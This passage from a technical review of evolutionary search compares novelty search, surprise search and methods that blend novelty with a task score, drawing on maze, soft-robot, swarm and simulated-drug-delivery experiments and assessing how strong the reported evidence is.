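### Does the search go from simple to complicated?

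Uniform sampling describes where the search ends up, but not the order in which it finds behaviours. Lehman and Stanley argue that with NEAT the order runs from simple behaviours to complicated ones. NEAT starts with small networks, and a network with five connections cannot do everything that one with five million can. Once the simple behaviours are no longer very novel, only more complicated ones will be. They think this order helps because the most complicated behaviours are often chaotic, and it makes sense to leave those until last.

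Network size limits how complicated a behaviour can be, but a large network can still produce a simple behaviour, such as driving straight into a wall. Lehman and Stanley accept this and call the order approximate. NEAT also adds connections under objective-based search, so the order can't by itself explain why novelty search does better.

The maze results offer little support for it either. Networks that solved the hard map under novelty search started with 22 connections and had 33 on average, so their complexity had not increased very much. Novelty search also solved mazes in Mouret's version, which started from random network structures, and in experiments by Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, which used a fixed network structure. The claim could still hold for harder tasks, which a small network might be unable to do.

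Simple behaviours aren't always useful. If driving off into empty space is easy and looks new every time, a search that goes from simple to complicated behaviours will spend its early generations on that. Complexity can also grow without producing anything interesting. Lehman and Stanley note that novelty search in a maze could go on forever, evolving networks that finish at slightly different points, and that a human observer would find the results underwhelming. *AI-GAs* argues more broadly that rewarding novelty alone is unlikely to reproduce the explosion of complexity that occurred on Earth.

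### The maze without outer walls

To test novelty search when behaviour has no natural limits, Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard map, so that robots could drive out into a large empty area. Novelty search solved this open map in 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search solved it in 2, which is not a significant difference. They did not test random selection of parents on the open map, but it had solved the enclosed map in 4 of 40 runs, so novelty search may have done no better than random selection on the open map.

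The larger space is part of the reason. If robots can also reach an area outside the maze that is 19 times the maze's size, the goal's share of the space falls to a twentieth, and uniform sampling would take 20 times as long to find it.

Removing the walls also changes what a robot has to do to be rewarded. In the enclosed maze, a robot that steers around a wall gets somewhere new, so novelty search indirectly rewards steering. Outside, a robot can get somewhere new by leaving at a slightly different angle from the last one. Novelty search then doesn't favour networks that can find their way through corridors, which are the networks needed to reach the goal.

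*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) likewise observes that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. In response to this worry, Velez and Clune argue that the search takes place in the space of behaviours, which is usually designed to have few dimensions, however many the genomes have. But the open maze also had a descriptor of only two numbers, so a behaviour space with few dimensions can still be too large.

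### Variety that has nothing to do with the task

A search can also waste evaluations inside an enclosed space if the descriptor includes something irrelevant. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of describing a maze robot by the direction it faces at the end. A robot that turns on the spot can face every direction without exploring the maze. Gomes and colleagues warn that a descriptor with too much detail can also draw the search to behaviours that don't matter for the task.

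The 1/p calculation shows when this harm occurs. Suppose a maze has 100 equal regions and the goal is one of them. Also recording which of ten directions the robot faces at the end makes 1,000 combinations, but the robot succeeds whichever way it faces, so ten of them count as solutions. The goal still fills 1% of the space, so the extra number should make little difference once the search can reach all of it.

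The damage comes earlier, while the robots are still evolving the ability to leave the start. Turning on the spot now counts as novel, so robots that do it compete for places in the population with robots that have got a little farther along a corridor. The archive also needs about ten times as many entries to cover the larger space equally well. This would explain why so many runs failed when Kistemaker and Whiteson added three irrelevant points to the descriptor.

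Pattern classification, in which a network sorts examples into categories such as pictures with and without a cat, is harder still because every part of the behaviour matters. Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to struggle with it, since nothing limits the possible behaviours as walls do in a maze or physics does for a walker. For 100 pictures, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of yes-or-no answers. If a behaviour is one such list and a solution must get at least 90 pictures right, only about one list in 65 quadrillion is a solution. Small networks cannot produce all of these lists equally easily, so the true odds may be quite different, but almost any new list would fail the task. A shorter descriptor, such as the number of correct answers in each category, would shrink the space at the risk of hiding stepping stones.

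### Nothing refines a solution

Novelty search does not select for improvements to a solution it has already found. Suppose a walker covers ten metres and one of its offspring covers 10.1 metres with the same gait. The offspring is an improvement, but it earns little novelty because its behaviour is almost identical to its parent's. An offspring that falls over in an unusual way may score higher. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) makes the same criticism of novelty search in tasks where rewards are rare, because the search may find a reward but cannot exploit it.

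Under uniform sampling, the search takes longer to reach a smaller goal. A maze goal with a radius of five units covers 25 times the area of one with a radius of one unit, so requiring the robot to finish within one unit instead of five makes the search about 25 times as long. A task score could guide a robot that had already finished four units away, since there would usually be no wall between it and the goal.

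The constant turnover that favours evolvability makes refinement harder. A good walker can remain in a population selected for fitness until one of its offspring walks better. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that under novelty search it may disappear before having enough offspring for that to happen.

Lehman and Stanley recommend taking the most promising results from novelty search and improving them with a task score. In Mouret's maze experiments, combining novelty with fitness found more exact solutions than novelty alone.

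### When chance looks like novelty

A robot can behave differently each time it runs the same controller, although the discussion so far has treated each candidate's behaviour as fixed. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) lists slightly inaccurate sensors and small differences in how a robot starts as common causes. The controller therefore has a range of possible descriptors, and a single trial records only one.

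Evidence that this causes trouble comes from quality diversity algorithms, which seek many different behaviours, each performed as well as possible. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) warns that these algorithms can build "illusory" archives, full of candidates whose recorded behaviour and performance are wrong. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) gives the example of a slow controller that appears to be the fastest because of a sensor glitch.

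Novelty search should have a similar problem, although these studies did not test it on its own. If each of the 250 robots in a generation had a 1% chance of a glitch that recorded a finishing position far from the true one, two or three would appear to have finished somewhere remote. They would get some of the highest novelty scores and become parents, but their offspring would inherit ordinary networks and finish in ordinary places.

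False positions could also enter the archive. If another robot later learned to reach one of those places reliably, it would get a lower novelty score because the archive already contained a behaviour from there. Over many generations, selection might favour unreliable robots, since a robot that finishes somewhere different on every trial has more chances to look new. Testing each offspring only once could not distinguish this unreliability from evolvability, because scattered results would look the same whether mutation or luck had caused them.

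Running every robot several times and averaging the results would reduce the problem, but ten trials per robot require ten times as many evaluations. Averages can also mislead, because a robot that turns left half the time and right the other half has an average position in the middle, where it may never have been.

### When objective-based search is the better choice

If small improvements in the task score lead to a solution, selecting for them is usually much faster than spreading the search over different behaviours. Suppose the goal is a string of 100 ones and the score is the number of ones. A program that flips one random bit at a time and keeps each improvement takes about 450 evaluations on average. If each string counted as a separate behaviour, sampling behaviours uniformly would take about 10³⁰. Few real tasks are this easy, but an imperfect score can still be useful. With Woolley's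 waypoints, objective-based search solved the hard maze as reliably as novelty search and about as quickly.

Objective-based search is also the natural choice when a working solution exists and needs to be made faster or more accurate. Even where novelty search would eventually do as well, a reliable task score saves the designer from choosing a descriptor. Novelty search makes more sense when the score is deceptive, the important differences in behaviour are easy to describe, and the task limits what a candidate can do.

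However, when one method fails, the other may fail too. In the open maze, where the task score was deceptive and the behaviour space was vast, both methods nearly always failed. For such cases, Lehman and Stanley suggest restricting the search with a minimal criterion, a condition that a candidate must meet before it is rewarded for novelty.

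## How surprise search works and how it compares with novelty search

Like novelty search, surprise search ignores the task score, but it rewards robots for finishing away from where the population's recent movement suggests they will finish. Yannakakis and Liapis proposed the method in *Searching for Surprise* in 2016. They took the idea from the field of computational creativity, where some researchers argue that creative work has to be unexpected as well as new and valuable.

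### The difference between new and unexpected

Yannakakis and Liapis explain the difference between novelty and surprise with a card game. Players turn over one card at a time and try to predict the next. If the first three cards are all different, the players start to expect a different card every time. A fourth unseen card is then new but not surprising, while a repeat of the first card is surprising but not new. An unfamiliar card can be both new and surprising if similar cards have started to repeat, because the players then expect another of the same kind.

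Novelty search compares each behaviour with an archive of earlier ones, and the order of the archive doesn't affect the scores. Surprise search depends on the order of past generations because that order shows which way the population is moving.

### Predicting where robots will finish

Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, divide the method into two steps, prediction and deviation. They write the prediction step as:

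p = m(h, k)

Here p is the set of prediction points, the behaviours that the program expects to see next. The prediction method is m, the number of past generations it uses is h, and the number of groups it follows is k. (In the novelty score, k was the number of neighbours.)

In the maze, the program records where each robot finishes, as novelty search does. It then sorts these positions into k groups with a standard algorithm called k-means, which starts with k provisional centres. K-means assigns each robot to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its robots, and repeats until the groups settle. In each new generation it starts from the previous generation's centres, so the program can match every centre with its predecessor. The program then draws a line from a group's older centre to its newer one and extends it by the same distance:

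p = c₁ + (c₁ − c₂)

The group's centre was at c₁ one generation ago and at c₂ two generations ago. The deviation step scores each robot by its average distance from the nearest prediction points:

s(i) = (1/n) Σ dist(i, pⱼ), summed over j = 1 to n

Here i is the robot, pⱼ is its j-th nearest prediction point, and n is the number of prediction points included in the score. The formula is the same as the one for the novelty score, except that it uses prediction points instead of observed behaviours.

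Suppose the program follows one group, whose centre was at (2, 0) and then at (4, 0). It predicts that the centre will move to (6, 0) next. A robot that finishes at (6, 0) scores 0 for surprise, even if no robot has ever been there. A robot that finishes at (4, 0) scores 2. One that finishes at (2, 0), where the centre was first, scores 4, and so does one that finishes at (10, 0), because the score depends only on distance from the prediction.

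Suppose we add a second prediction point at (0, 7). With n = 1, the scores stay the same, because (6, 0) is still the nearest prediction to each of these robots. With n = 2, the robot at (6, 0) scores 4.61 and the one at (2, 0) scores 5.64. A larger n therefore gives a positive score to a robot that lands exactly on one prediction but far from the others.

k determines how much detail the program tracks. With k = 1, it predicts only the average position of the population. If half the robots moved left and half moved right by the same distance, the average would not change, and the program would predict a position midway between the two groups. The largest possible k is the population size. The values that worked best in the mazes were between 100 and 220 for a population of 250, so the groups contained only one to three robots on average. The "movement" of such a small group may just be the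 distance between two unrelated robots that finished near each other in successive generations.

The program needs at least two past generations to make a prediction, because one position doesn't give a direction. Gravina and colleagues used the minimum, h = 2, so the program had no predictions for the first two generations and selected robots at random. When a group loses all its robots from one generation to the next, the program leaves the group's prediction point where it is until a robot finishes nearby, so these points act as a small, temporary memory.

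Yannakakis and Liapis compare novelty to position and surprise to velocity. Surprise is more like acceleration, because a group that keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction ends up where the program predicted and gets no reward. If the group stops moving, the program predicts that it will stay where it is, so surprise search rewards distance from the population's last position, much as novelty search does.

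### Going back without a penalty

In the example, the robot that returned to (2, 0) scored higher than the one that reached a new place at (6, 0). Gravina and colleagues call such a return backtracking, and novelty search's archive usually discourages it.

Going back may help because the second visit involves a different network. Suppose that when robots first reach a junction, no small mutation to their networks would make their offspring take the correct exit. The search moves on, and the networks gain connections. When a robot later returns to the junction, a small mutation might be enough to send its offspring the right way.

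The population can also get stuck alternating between two places. If the group in the example returns from (4, 0) to (2, 0), the program extends that movement and predicts (0, 0). Going back to (4, 0) then scores 4, and the program predicts (6, 0) again. The population could repeat this forever and score 4 every time.

Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Coupling Novelty and Surprise for Evolutionary Divergence*, illustrate this danger with an agent that moves between numbered points joined by paths. An agent rewarded for novelty might visit points 1, 3, 6, 7 and 4 but miss points 2, 5 and 8 because it would have to retrace its steps to reach them. An agent rewarded for surprise might retrace its steps, but it could also keep circling through the same points.

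### How surprise search differs from artificial curiosity

Some methods in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, also reward surprise. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on artificial curiosity, the agent builds a lasting model of its world and earns rewards for experiences that improve the model, so it gains little from returning to a place it has learned to predict. Surprise search predicts the population's next move from its latest movements and rewards any departure from that prediction, whether or not this makes later predictions more accurate. Because it keeps no lasting model, it can reward the same place again whenever the population starts moving away from it.

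Several recent methods use "surprise" in this other sense. In *SuS* (2026), a model predicts the state that follows an agent's action. The program multiplies the prediction error by a measure of how much the agent's strategy has changed, so random noise alone earns little reward. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) adds a novelty score, which is a network's error in reconstructing an image, to a model's error in predicting the next state. Both methods predict the consequences of one agent's action, while surprise search predicts how a population will behave.

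*AutoDiscovery* (2025) applies surprise to scientific hypotheses, rewarding those whose test results greatly change a language model's beliefs. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) tried updating those beliefs as evidence accumulated, so that a finding would no longer count as surprising if earlier results had already suggested it. Changing the reward hardly affected the search, so the researchers also had to change how the system chose its next hypothesis. Surprise search has less of this problem because it uses its changing score directly to choose parents.

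### Results on four mazes

In *Surprise Search* (2016), Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis ran the first experimental test, using Lehman and Stanley's medium and hard maps. On the hard map, surprise search succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and novelty search in 48. Surprise search needed an average of 21,390 evaluations and novelty search 27,167, but the difference was not significant.

Both methods almost always solved the hard maze, which made it difficult to compare them, so Gravina and colleagues added two harder mazes for the 2017 study. The "very hard" maze is the hard maze with more dead ends, and the "extremely hard" maze has a longer and more winding route. They ran each method 100 times per maze, with NEAT and a population of 250. The limit was 75,000 evaluations on the two older mazes and 250,000 on the new ones.

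| Maze | Shortest route | Surprise search, runs solved | Novelty search, runs solved | Surprise search, average evaluations | Novelty search, average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 360 units | 99 | 93 | 23,566 | 28,493 |
| Very hard | 442 units | 99 | 85 | 76,261 | 115,600 |
| Extremely hard | 552 units | 67 | 48 | 154,794 | 178,045 |

On the medium map, surprise search succeeded in every run and needed an average of 16,084 evaluations, compared with 19,814 for novelty search. Objective-based search failed in 29 of its 100 runs on that map and never solved either of the new mazes.

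The averages appear to include each failed run at the full evaluation limit. Objective-based search rarely solved the hard map, and its average there was 73,643 evaluations, just below the limit of 75,000. If failed runs are counted this way, the averages reflect both speed and reliability. Successful runs alone would average about 75,000 evaluations for surprise search and 92,000 for novelty search on the very hard maze, and about 108,000 and 100,000 on the extremely hard maze. Surprise search did better on the extremely hard maze because it solved it in more runs, even though its successful runs were no faster. The two methods had solved that maze about equally often after 100,000 evaluations, and surprise search pulled ahead later.

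In 2017, Gravina and colleagues reported that surprise search was significantly faster than novelty search on both new mazes. Gravina's doctoral thesis, *Searching for the Unexpected* (2019), reanalysed the evaluation counts with a stricter test, which allows for the greater risk of a chance difference when many pairs of algorithms are compared. Under this test, surprise search was significantly faster than novelty search only on the very hard maze. The difference in solved runs on the extremely hard maze is still fairly convincing, since chance would produce a gap as large as 67 to 48 only about 1% of the time.

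The researchers' choice of settings may also have favoured surprise search. For each maze, they tried 24 combinations of k and n for surprise search and kept the best, but they tried only six numbers of neighbours for novelty search. The larger set was more likely to include a combination that happened to suit the maze. The researchers also used Lehman and Stanley's original archive rule for novelty search, although Gomes and colleagues had found that adding random robots to the archive worked better. A better-tuned novelty search might have narrowed the gap.

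Surprise search also produced much larger networks. On the hard maze, its successful networks averaged 52 connections, compared with 33 for novelty search. The averages were 102 and 42 on the very hard maze, and 158 and 42 on the extremely hard one. Surprise search used fewer evaluations on average, so longer runs can't explain the difference. Larger networks take longer to simulate, so counting evaluations understates surprise search's computing time. Gravina and colleagues caution that a larger network isn't necessarily a better one.

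They report that surprise search spread robots more evenly through the mazes, but this evidence is weaker because it compares only one typical run of each algorithm per maze. On the medium map, surprise search scored 0.67 for evenness and novelty search 0.63, where 1 is perfectly even. In the other 2017 study, which used different settings for surprise search, a typical run on the same map scored only 0.60.

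### What happens without real predictions

To test whether surprise search depends on its predictions, Gravina and colleagues ran two altered versions, one of which replaced the prediction points with random points in the maze. That version succeeded in few runs on the medium map and none on the two new mazes, so rewarding distance from arbitrary points isn't enough.

The other version measured each robot's distance from the centres of the current generation's groups, without predicting where those centres would move next. It resembles novelty search, but it compares robots with group centres instead of with other individual robots, and it has no archive. It solved the hard map in about 61 of 100 runs, the very hard maze in 88 and the extremely hard maze in 39. Surprise search did better on all three and was significantly faster on the two new mazes, which suggests that predicting movement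 helps.

However, if a robot finishes somewhere remote and k-means puts it in a group by itself, the group's centre is the robot's own position. With n = 1, this version gives the robot a score of 0, although it may be the most unusual in the population. This could partly explain the poor result on the hard map, where n was 1. On the very hard maze, n was 2 and the version without predictions did about as well as novelty search. Gravina and colleagues reused the values of k and n chosen for surprise search, without tuning them for this version. A fairer test would measure distance from the previous generation's centres. This would remove the assumption that groups keep moving in the same direction, without letting a robot help to set the centre that determines its own score.

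### Sixty generated mazes

To find out whether the results depended on tuning, Gravina and colleagues generated 60 mazes and used the same settings on all of them. They took k = 200 and n = 2 from the very hard maze and used 15 neighbours for novelty search. The generator worked like the one Lehman and Stanley had used, dividing each maze between two and six times. The start was always in the lower left corner and the goal in the upper right. Each method had 50 runs per maze, or 3,000 in total, with up to 150,000 evaluations per run. Gravina's thesis gives the number of successes:

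| Method | Runs solved, of 3,000 | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise search | 1,997 | 71,865 |
| Surprise search without predictions | 1,907 | 75,531 |
| Novelty search | 1,838 | 76,225 |
| Objective-based search | 1,676 | 84,398 |
| Surprise search with random predictions | 846 | 118,668 |
| Random scores | 741 | 123,558 |

Surprise search had more successes than novelty search in 40% of the mazes, and novelty search had more in 8%. They tied in the rest. These percentages are a poor measure of the size of the advantage, because one extra success in 50 runs was enough to win a maze. Across all runs, surprise search succeeded 67% of the time and novelty search 61%. Mazes where objective-based search often failed were also harder for the other two methods.

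This is better evidence for surprise search than the four-maze study, because the researchers didn't tune the settings to these mazes, but the advantage is smaller. In the stricter test in Gravina's thesis, surprise search and novelty search did not differ significantly in the number of evaluations.

Full surprise search solved 159 more runs than novelty search, and the version without predictions solved 69 more, so more than two-fifths of the advantage appeared without any prediction. Using group centres may have helped, or the archive may have held novelty search back. Gomes and colleagues had already found that novelty search could reach the goal about as often without an archive if it used few neighbours. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run novelty search without an archive on the same mazes.

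### Soft robots and game weapons

The maze experiments covered only one kind of task and used a descriptor with only two numbers. Gravina's thesis also tests surprise search on simulated soft robots, built from small cubes of different materials that fill part of a larger block. Two of the materials expand and contract in alternation, and two others, one soft and one stiff, move only when their neighbours push or pull them. An evolved network like those in Picbreeder determines which material, if any, goes at each point in the block.

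The robot had to travel as far as possible, and the descriptor was its path over time. The program grouped similar paths, found each group's average path, and extended the movement of that average point by point to predict the next one. Gravina tested blocks from three to ten cubes wide and ran each method 90 times at each size.

Surprise search and novelty search did about equally well. Depending on the size of the block, the best robots averaged between 9.3 and 11.4 body lengths with surprise search, between 8.9 and 11.5 with novelty search, and between 7.5 and 9.3 with objective-based search. Surprise search was significantly better than novelty search at only one size, where it averaged 10.7 body lengths compared with 9.9. Surprise search still worked with the longer descriptor, but it mostly lost the advantage it had in the mazes.

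Surprise search produced a wider range of bodies at all eight sizes. Gravina measured this by how much of the block each robot filled and how much stiff material it contained. Neither measure was part of the descriptor, so this variety was a side effect of rewarding unexpected paths. It could be useful to someone who wants a choice of designs, but it didn't make the best robots travel farther.

Gravina and colleagues also used surprise search to design weapons for a first-person shooter game. They defined a weapon's behaviour as the places where simulated players died while testing it, recorded as a heat map. The program predicted the next heat map by extending the change between past ones. The weapons also had to meet requirements for balance and effectiveness. The study shows that surprise search can work with a different kind of behaviour and prediction, but its success also depended on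 those requirements.

### Combining novelty and surprise

Novelty search and surprise search have different weaknesses, so Gravina and colleagues tried combining them. Their second 2017 study added the two scores together, still without a task score:

ns(i) = λ · n(i) + (1 − λ) · s(i)

Here n(i) is the novelty score, s(i) is the surprise score, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A higher λ gives more weight to novelty.

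Adding novelty can break the loop between (2, 0) and (4, 0). Suppose both positions are in the archive, the program predicts (6, 0), and the novelty score uses one neighbour. A robot that returns to (2, 0) scores 4 for surprise and 0 for novelty. Another robot finishes at (4, 3), where no robot has been, and scores 3.61 for surprise and 3 for novelty. Surprise alone would favour the first robot, but with λ = 0.6 the combined scores are 1.60 and 3.24, so the second robot scores higher.

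Combining novelty and surprise also helps to keep promising robots. A surprising robot may lose its surprise score after one generation, because the program updates its predictions to include the new behaviour. If no other robots behave like it, its novelty score stays high, so it has more time to produce offspring.

Gravina and colleagues tried 11 values of λ on each of three mazes. They then ran each method another 50 times, using the best value for that maze:

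| Maze | Best λ | Novelty, average evaluations | Surprise, average evaluations | Combined, average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.6 | 19,000 | 15,600 | 13,800 |
| Hard | 0.6 | 27,200 | 23,700 | 19,600 |
| Very hard | 0.3 | 110,400 | 68,600 | 56,700 |

The combination was significantly faster than novelty search on the hard and very hard mazes, but not significantly faster than surprise search on any of them. The best weight also varied, which is a problem for anyone who can't run hundreds of trials to find it. If the prediction points lie far outside the population, surprise scores can be much larger than novelty scores and dominate the total even with a lower weight, so a λ of 0.6 doesn't mean that novelty determines 60% of the result.

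The results on the 60 generated mazes are more convincing, because Gravina kept λ at 0.6 throughout. The combined method succeeded in 2,123 of the 3,000 runs, compared with 1,997 for surprise search and 1,838 for novelty search. It averaged 67,000 evaluations, and its lead over both was significant even under the stricter test.

Gravina also tested a version that doesn't need a weight. It treats novelty and surprise as separate goals and favours robots that no other robot beats on both. This version solved 2,116 runs on the generated mazes, almost as many as the weighted version. On the extremely hard maze it solved 48 of 50 runs, compared with 43 for the weighted version.

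The combination also did well with soft robots. *Fusing Novelty and Surprise for Evolving Robot Morphologies* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2018) found that it was generally more efficient and reliable across the eight block sizes, although surprise search alone explored the widest range of bodies.

Gravina and colleagues call novelty and surprise "orthogonal", meaning that they measure independent qualities. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) instead places them on a continuous spectrum, though its argument is about information in brains and learning machines, not the distances used in surprise search. "Orthogonal" is also too strong for surprise search, because when the population stops moving, robots far from the others score highly on both measures. Combining the measures can still help, because they only need to rank robots differently some of the time.

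### Whether backtracking explains the results

Gravina and colleagues suggest that surprise search does better in mazes because it can return to earlier areas, an explanation that anonymous reviewers of one of their papers had proposed. The explanation is consistent with the larger networks that surprise search evolves, which could develop as the search revisits the same areas with more complex robots. But the larger networks could have other causes, and Gravina acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for the explanation.

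*Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2018) studies a version of surprise search that also compares each robot's task score with those of similar robots. When Gravina added an archive of past behaviours to this version, performance dropped significantly. This is the best hint that the explanation is right, because an archive discourages robots from going back. However, the archive also changed which robots counted as similar, which could have caused some of the drop.

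Novelty search also backtracked in Salehi and colleagues' spiral experiments, so backtracking isn't unique to surprise search. Surprise search may backtrack sooner or more often, but nobody has shown this. A direct test would be to trace the ancestors of the robots that solved a maze and count how many had returned to an area the search had left.

It is also unclear how good the predictions need to be. Gravina and colleagues used the simplest method, a straight line through two points, and expect better results from methods that use more history or a trained neural network. They haven't tested this, and greater accuracy could make the search worse. If the program predicted every robot's position perfectly, every robot would land on a prediction point and, with n = 1, score 0, so selection couldn't favour any robot over another. But random predictions did badly, so the best predictor may follow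 the population's general movement but miss the unusual robots.

Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis invented surprise search and ran all of these experiments themselves, mostly with the same mazes and software. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, includes surprise search but relies on their results. Independent tests matter because surprise search's advantage over novelty search is modest and depends on how well the researchers tuned each method. A good first test would repeat the 60-maze comparison with a random archive for novelty search.

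## Adding the task score back through limits, weights and second objectives

Novelty search can fail to find a solution when the behaviour space is large, and it doesn't refine the solutions it finds. Researchers have therefore added the task score back into selection while still rewarding novelty. But a score that once trapped the population in a dead end can do so again. The risk depends on how much the score influences which candidates become parents.

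### Conditions a candidate must meet

Lehman and Stanley's minimal criteria novelty search, from 2010, gives the task score very little influence. The experimenter chooses a condition, called the minimal criterion. Candidates that fail it score 0, and the program ranks the others by novelty alone. The idea comes from nature, where every organism has to survive long enough to reproduce but can do so in countless ways.

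In the maze without outer walls, the condition could be that the robot finishes inside the original boundary. Robots that drive off into empty space then get no reward, however new their positions are, so the search only has to cover the maze. The condition doesn't depend on where the goal is, so it can't draw robots into a dead end.

Lehman and Stanley tried the method on two maze tasks, where it found solutions more consistently than novelty search or objective-based search. Gomes and colleagues describe these results and several drawbacks in their 2013 study of robot swarms. Choosing a condition requires knowledge of the task, and a condition that excludes too much may exclude some kinds of solution. A strict condition also wastes evaluations if most mutations of a qualifying candidate fail it. If no candidate in the starting population qualifies, they all score 0 and the search is effectively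 random.

This last problem could easily arise in the swarm study's charging-station task, where only about 1% of random controllers kept even one robot alive until the end. If controllers had to keep at least one robot alive to qualify, a starting population of 100 random controllers would contain no qualifying controller about 37% of the time. The experimenter would then have to evolve one by other means and start the search from it.

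Deception can return if the stepping stones to a good solution fail the condition. Suppose a two-legged walker must stay upright for three seconds to qualify. A robot that has just begun to swing its legs in a rhythm but falls after two seconds gets no reward, while one that stands still for the whole trial qualifies.

### Raising the bar during the run

Gomes and colleagues avoided the starting problem with a progressive version, which they introduced in 2012. The condition is a minimum task score, and it begins at the lowest possible value, so every candidate qualifies at first. The program then raises the bar as the population improves:

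m(g) = m(g − 1) + S · max(0, v(g) − m(g − 1))

Here m(g) is the bar in generation g, and v(g) is the task score at a chosen percentile of the current population. S is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the bar rises. In the swarm study, v was the median and S was 0.25. If the bar is at 0 and the median score is 0.2, the bar rises to 0.05. If the median then rises to 0.3, the bar rises to 0.1125. If the median falls below the bar, the bar does not change.

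The charging-station task was a good test because its score was deceptive. The score depended mostly on how many robots survived and slightly on their average energy. Selection on this score alone came close to the maximum in 10 of 30 runs, but in another 10 it never produced a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive. Some unsuccessful runs produced swarms in which one robot occupied the station until the end while the others ran out of energy. In others, the robots barely moved, which saved energy but kept them from finding the station.

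Novelty search did well on this task when the descriptor contained only the number of survivors and their average energy, and the progressive version did no better. When the researchers added the robots' average speed and distance from the station, novelty search used most of its evaluations on swarms with one survivor or none, because new combinations of speed and distance are easy to find without keeping any robots alive. With this larger descriptor, the progressive version scored significantly higher. It found the same broad range of behaviours as novelty search but used more of its evaluations on the successful ones.

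However, a minimum task score can exclude a stepping stone, and this minimum never falls. In the maze example, the robot in the dead end scored 260 and the one in the corridor scored 180. Once the minimum passes 180, the corridor robot gets no reward, while robots in the dead end can still get rewards for small differences in position. The progressive version escaped the traps in the charging-station task, but those traps have low scores, since a swarm with one survivor scores far below a swarm with several. A maze with a dead end right beside the goal would be a harder test.

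### A quality limit in a system from 2026

*SCOPE* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar limit to candidates that are themselves scoring functions. It addresses problems such as route planning, where the true score is hidden and the program can query it only a few times, usually 64. A language model writes substitute scoring functions to guide the search between queries. The program rates each function by the true scores of the solutions the search finds with it.

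A function counts as novel if it ranks a fixed set of sample solutions differently from other functions and uses different features of the problem. Only functions of adequate quality can compete on novelty. The program then chooses the parent with the highest value of:

λq · (1 − Q) + λn · ν + λe · b

Q is the function's quality rank, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, and ν is its novelty. The bonus b is larger for functions that the program has rarely used as parents. The three λ values are weights, so SCOPE combines a limit with a weighted blend.

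Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On two routing problems, results were 2.5% to 6.3% worse without novelty and 2.8% to 6.4% worse when quality didn't guide the choice of parents. Novelty and quality seem to help about equally, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. The limit could still cause deception if a scoring function performs badly but is one revision away from an excellent one. Quality is also a rank among the functions tried so far, so a function that was once good enough may stop being so as better ones appear.

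### Blending the two scores

A limit ignores differences in task score among the candidates that pass it. A linear blend takes these differences into account for the whole population:

score(i) = w · f(i) + (1 − w) · n(i)

Here f(i) is candidate i's task score, n(i) is its novelty score, and w is the weight on the task score, between 0 and 1. The two scores can have very different ranges, so the program first rescales each to run from 0 to 1. It subtracts the lowest value in the population and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest.

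The weight can change which robot becomes a parent. Suppose a third robot has finished in a far corner of the maze, and the novelty scores are as follows:

| Robot | Task score | Novelty score | Blend, w = 0.75 | Blend, w = 0.5 | Blend, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dead end | 260 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| In the corridor | 180 | 12 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| In the far corner | 60 | 14 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

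With w = 0.75, the program chooses the robot in the dead end, and with w = 0.1 it chooses the one in the corner. It chooses the stepping stone, the robot in the corridor, only if w is between about 0.22 and 0.68. Above that range, the task score misleads the search again. A designer can't calculate this range in advance, because it depends on how misleading the task score is.

Rescaling by the highest and lowest values also means that a single outlier can reverse the order of two robots whose behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose a fourth robot scores 60 on the task and 102 for novelty. The corridor robot's rescaled novelty drops from 0.83 to 0.10, and with w = 0.5 its blend falls to 0.35, below the dead-end robot's 0.50.

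Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, tested the blend on a box-pushing task with a deceptive score and many more possible behaviours than the problems in earlier studies. They found that novelty alone did no better than selection on the task score, while the blend did better than both. This result fits the idea that novelty search slows down as the behaviour space grows, but it comes from only one task.

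In the swarm study, Gomes and colleagues tried three weights and kept the one that gave the task score 25% of the total. Like the progressive version, this blend beat novelty search when both used the larger descriptor and matched it when both used the smaller one. The best weight may differ between tasks, so experimenters usually have to find it by trial and error.

### An early lead that didn't last

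A fixed weight can also suit one stage of a run better than another. *Novelty Search Employed into the Development of Cancer Treatment Simulations* (Tsompanas, Bull and colleagues, 2021) blended novelty with the task score to design simulated nanoparticles that carry a drug to a tumour. Each design had six parameters, including how strongly the particles stick to cells and the oxygen level at which they release the drug. The task score was the number of cancer cells left after three simulated days, averaged over five trials. The descriptor was the particles' average final position.

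The program tried to make this value as small as possible:

cancer cells left / 1,400 − novelty / s

A larger s gives less weight to novelty. Tsompanas and colleagues tried values from 200 to 1,000. With s = 200, moving the particles 10 units farther from earlier results was worth as much as killing 70 more cancer cells. With s = 800, the particles had to move 40 units farther to be worth the same.

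With s = 200, the search didn't improve on the best design in its random starting population. With s at 600 or above, the blend had found better designs than an ordinary genetic algorithm by the fourth generation, but after ten generations the genetic algorithm was ahead. Tsompanas and colleagues suggest that the reward for novelty was by then pulling the population away from its best designs. Here the task score guided the search better than novelty did, which is the opposite of deception.

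The experiment used only 20 designs per generation and three starting populations, so the early lead could be partly luck. Ten generations also gave the genetic algorithm little time to get stuck, so its final lead doesn't rule out a longer-term advantage for novelty. Like Lehman and Stanley, Tsompanas and colleagues recommend using novelty first and then the task score.

### Changing the weight during a run

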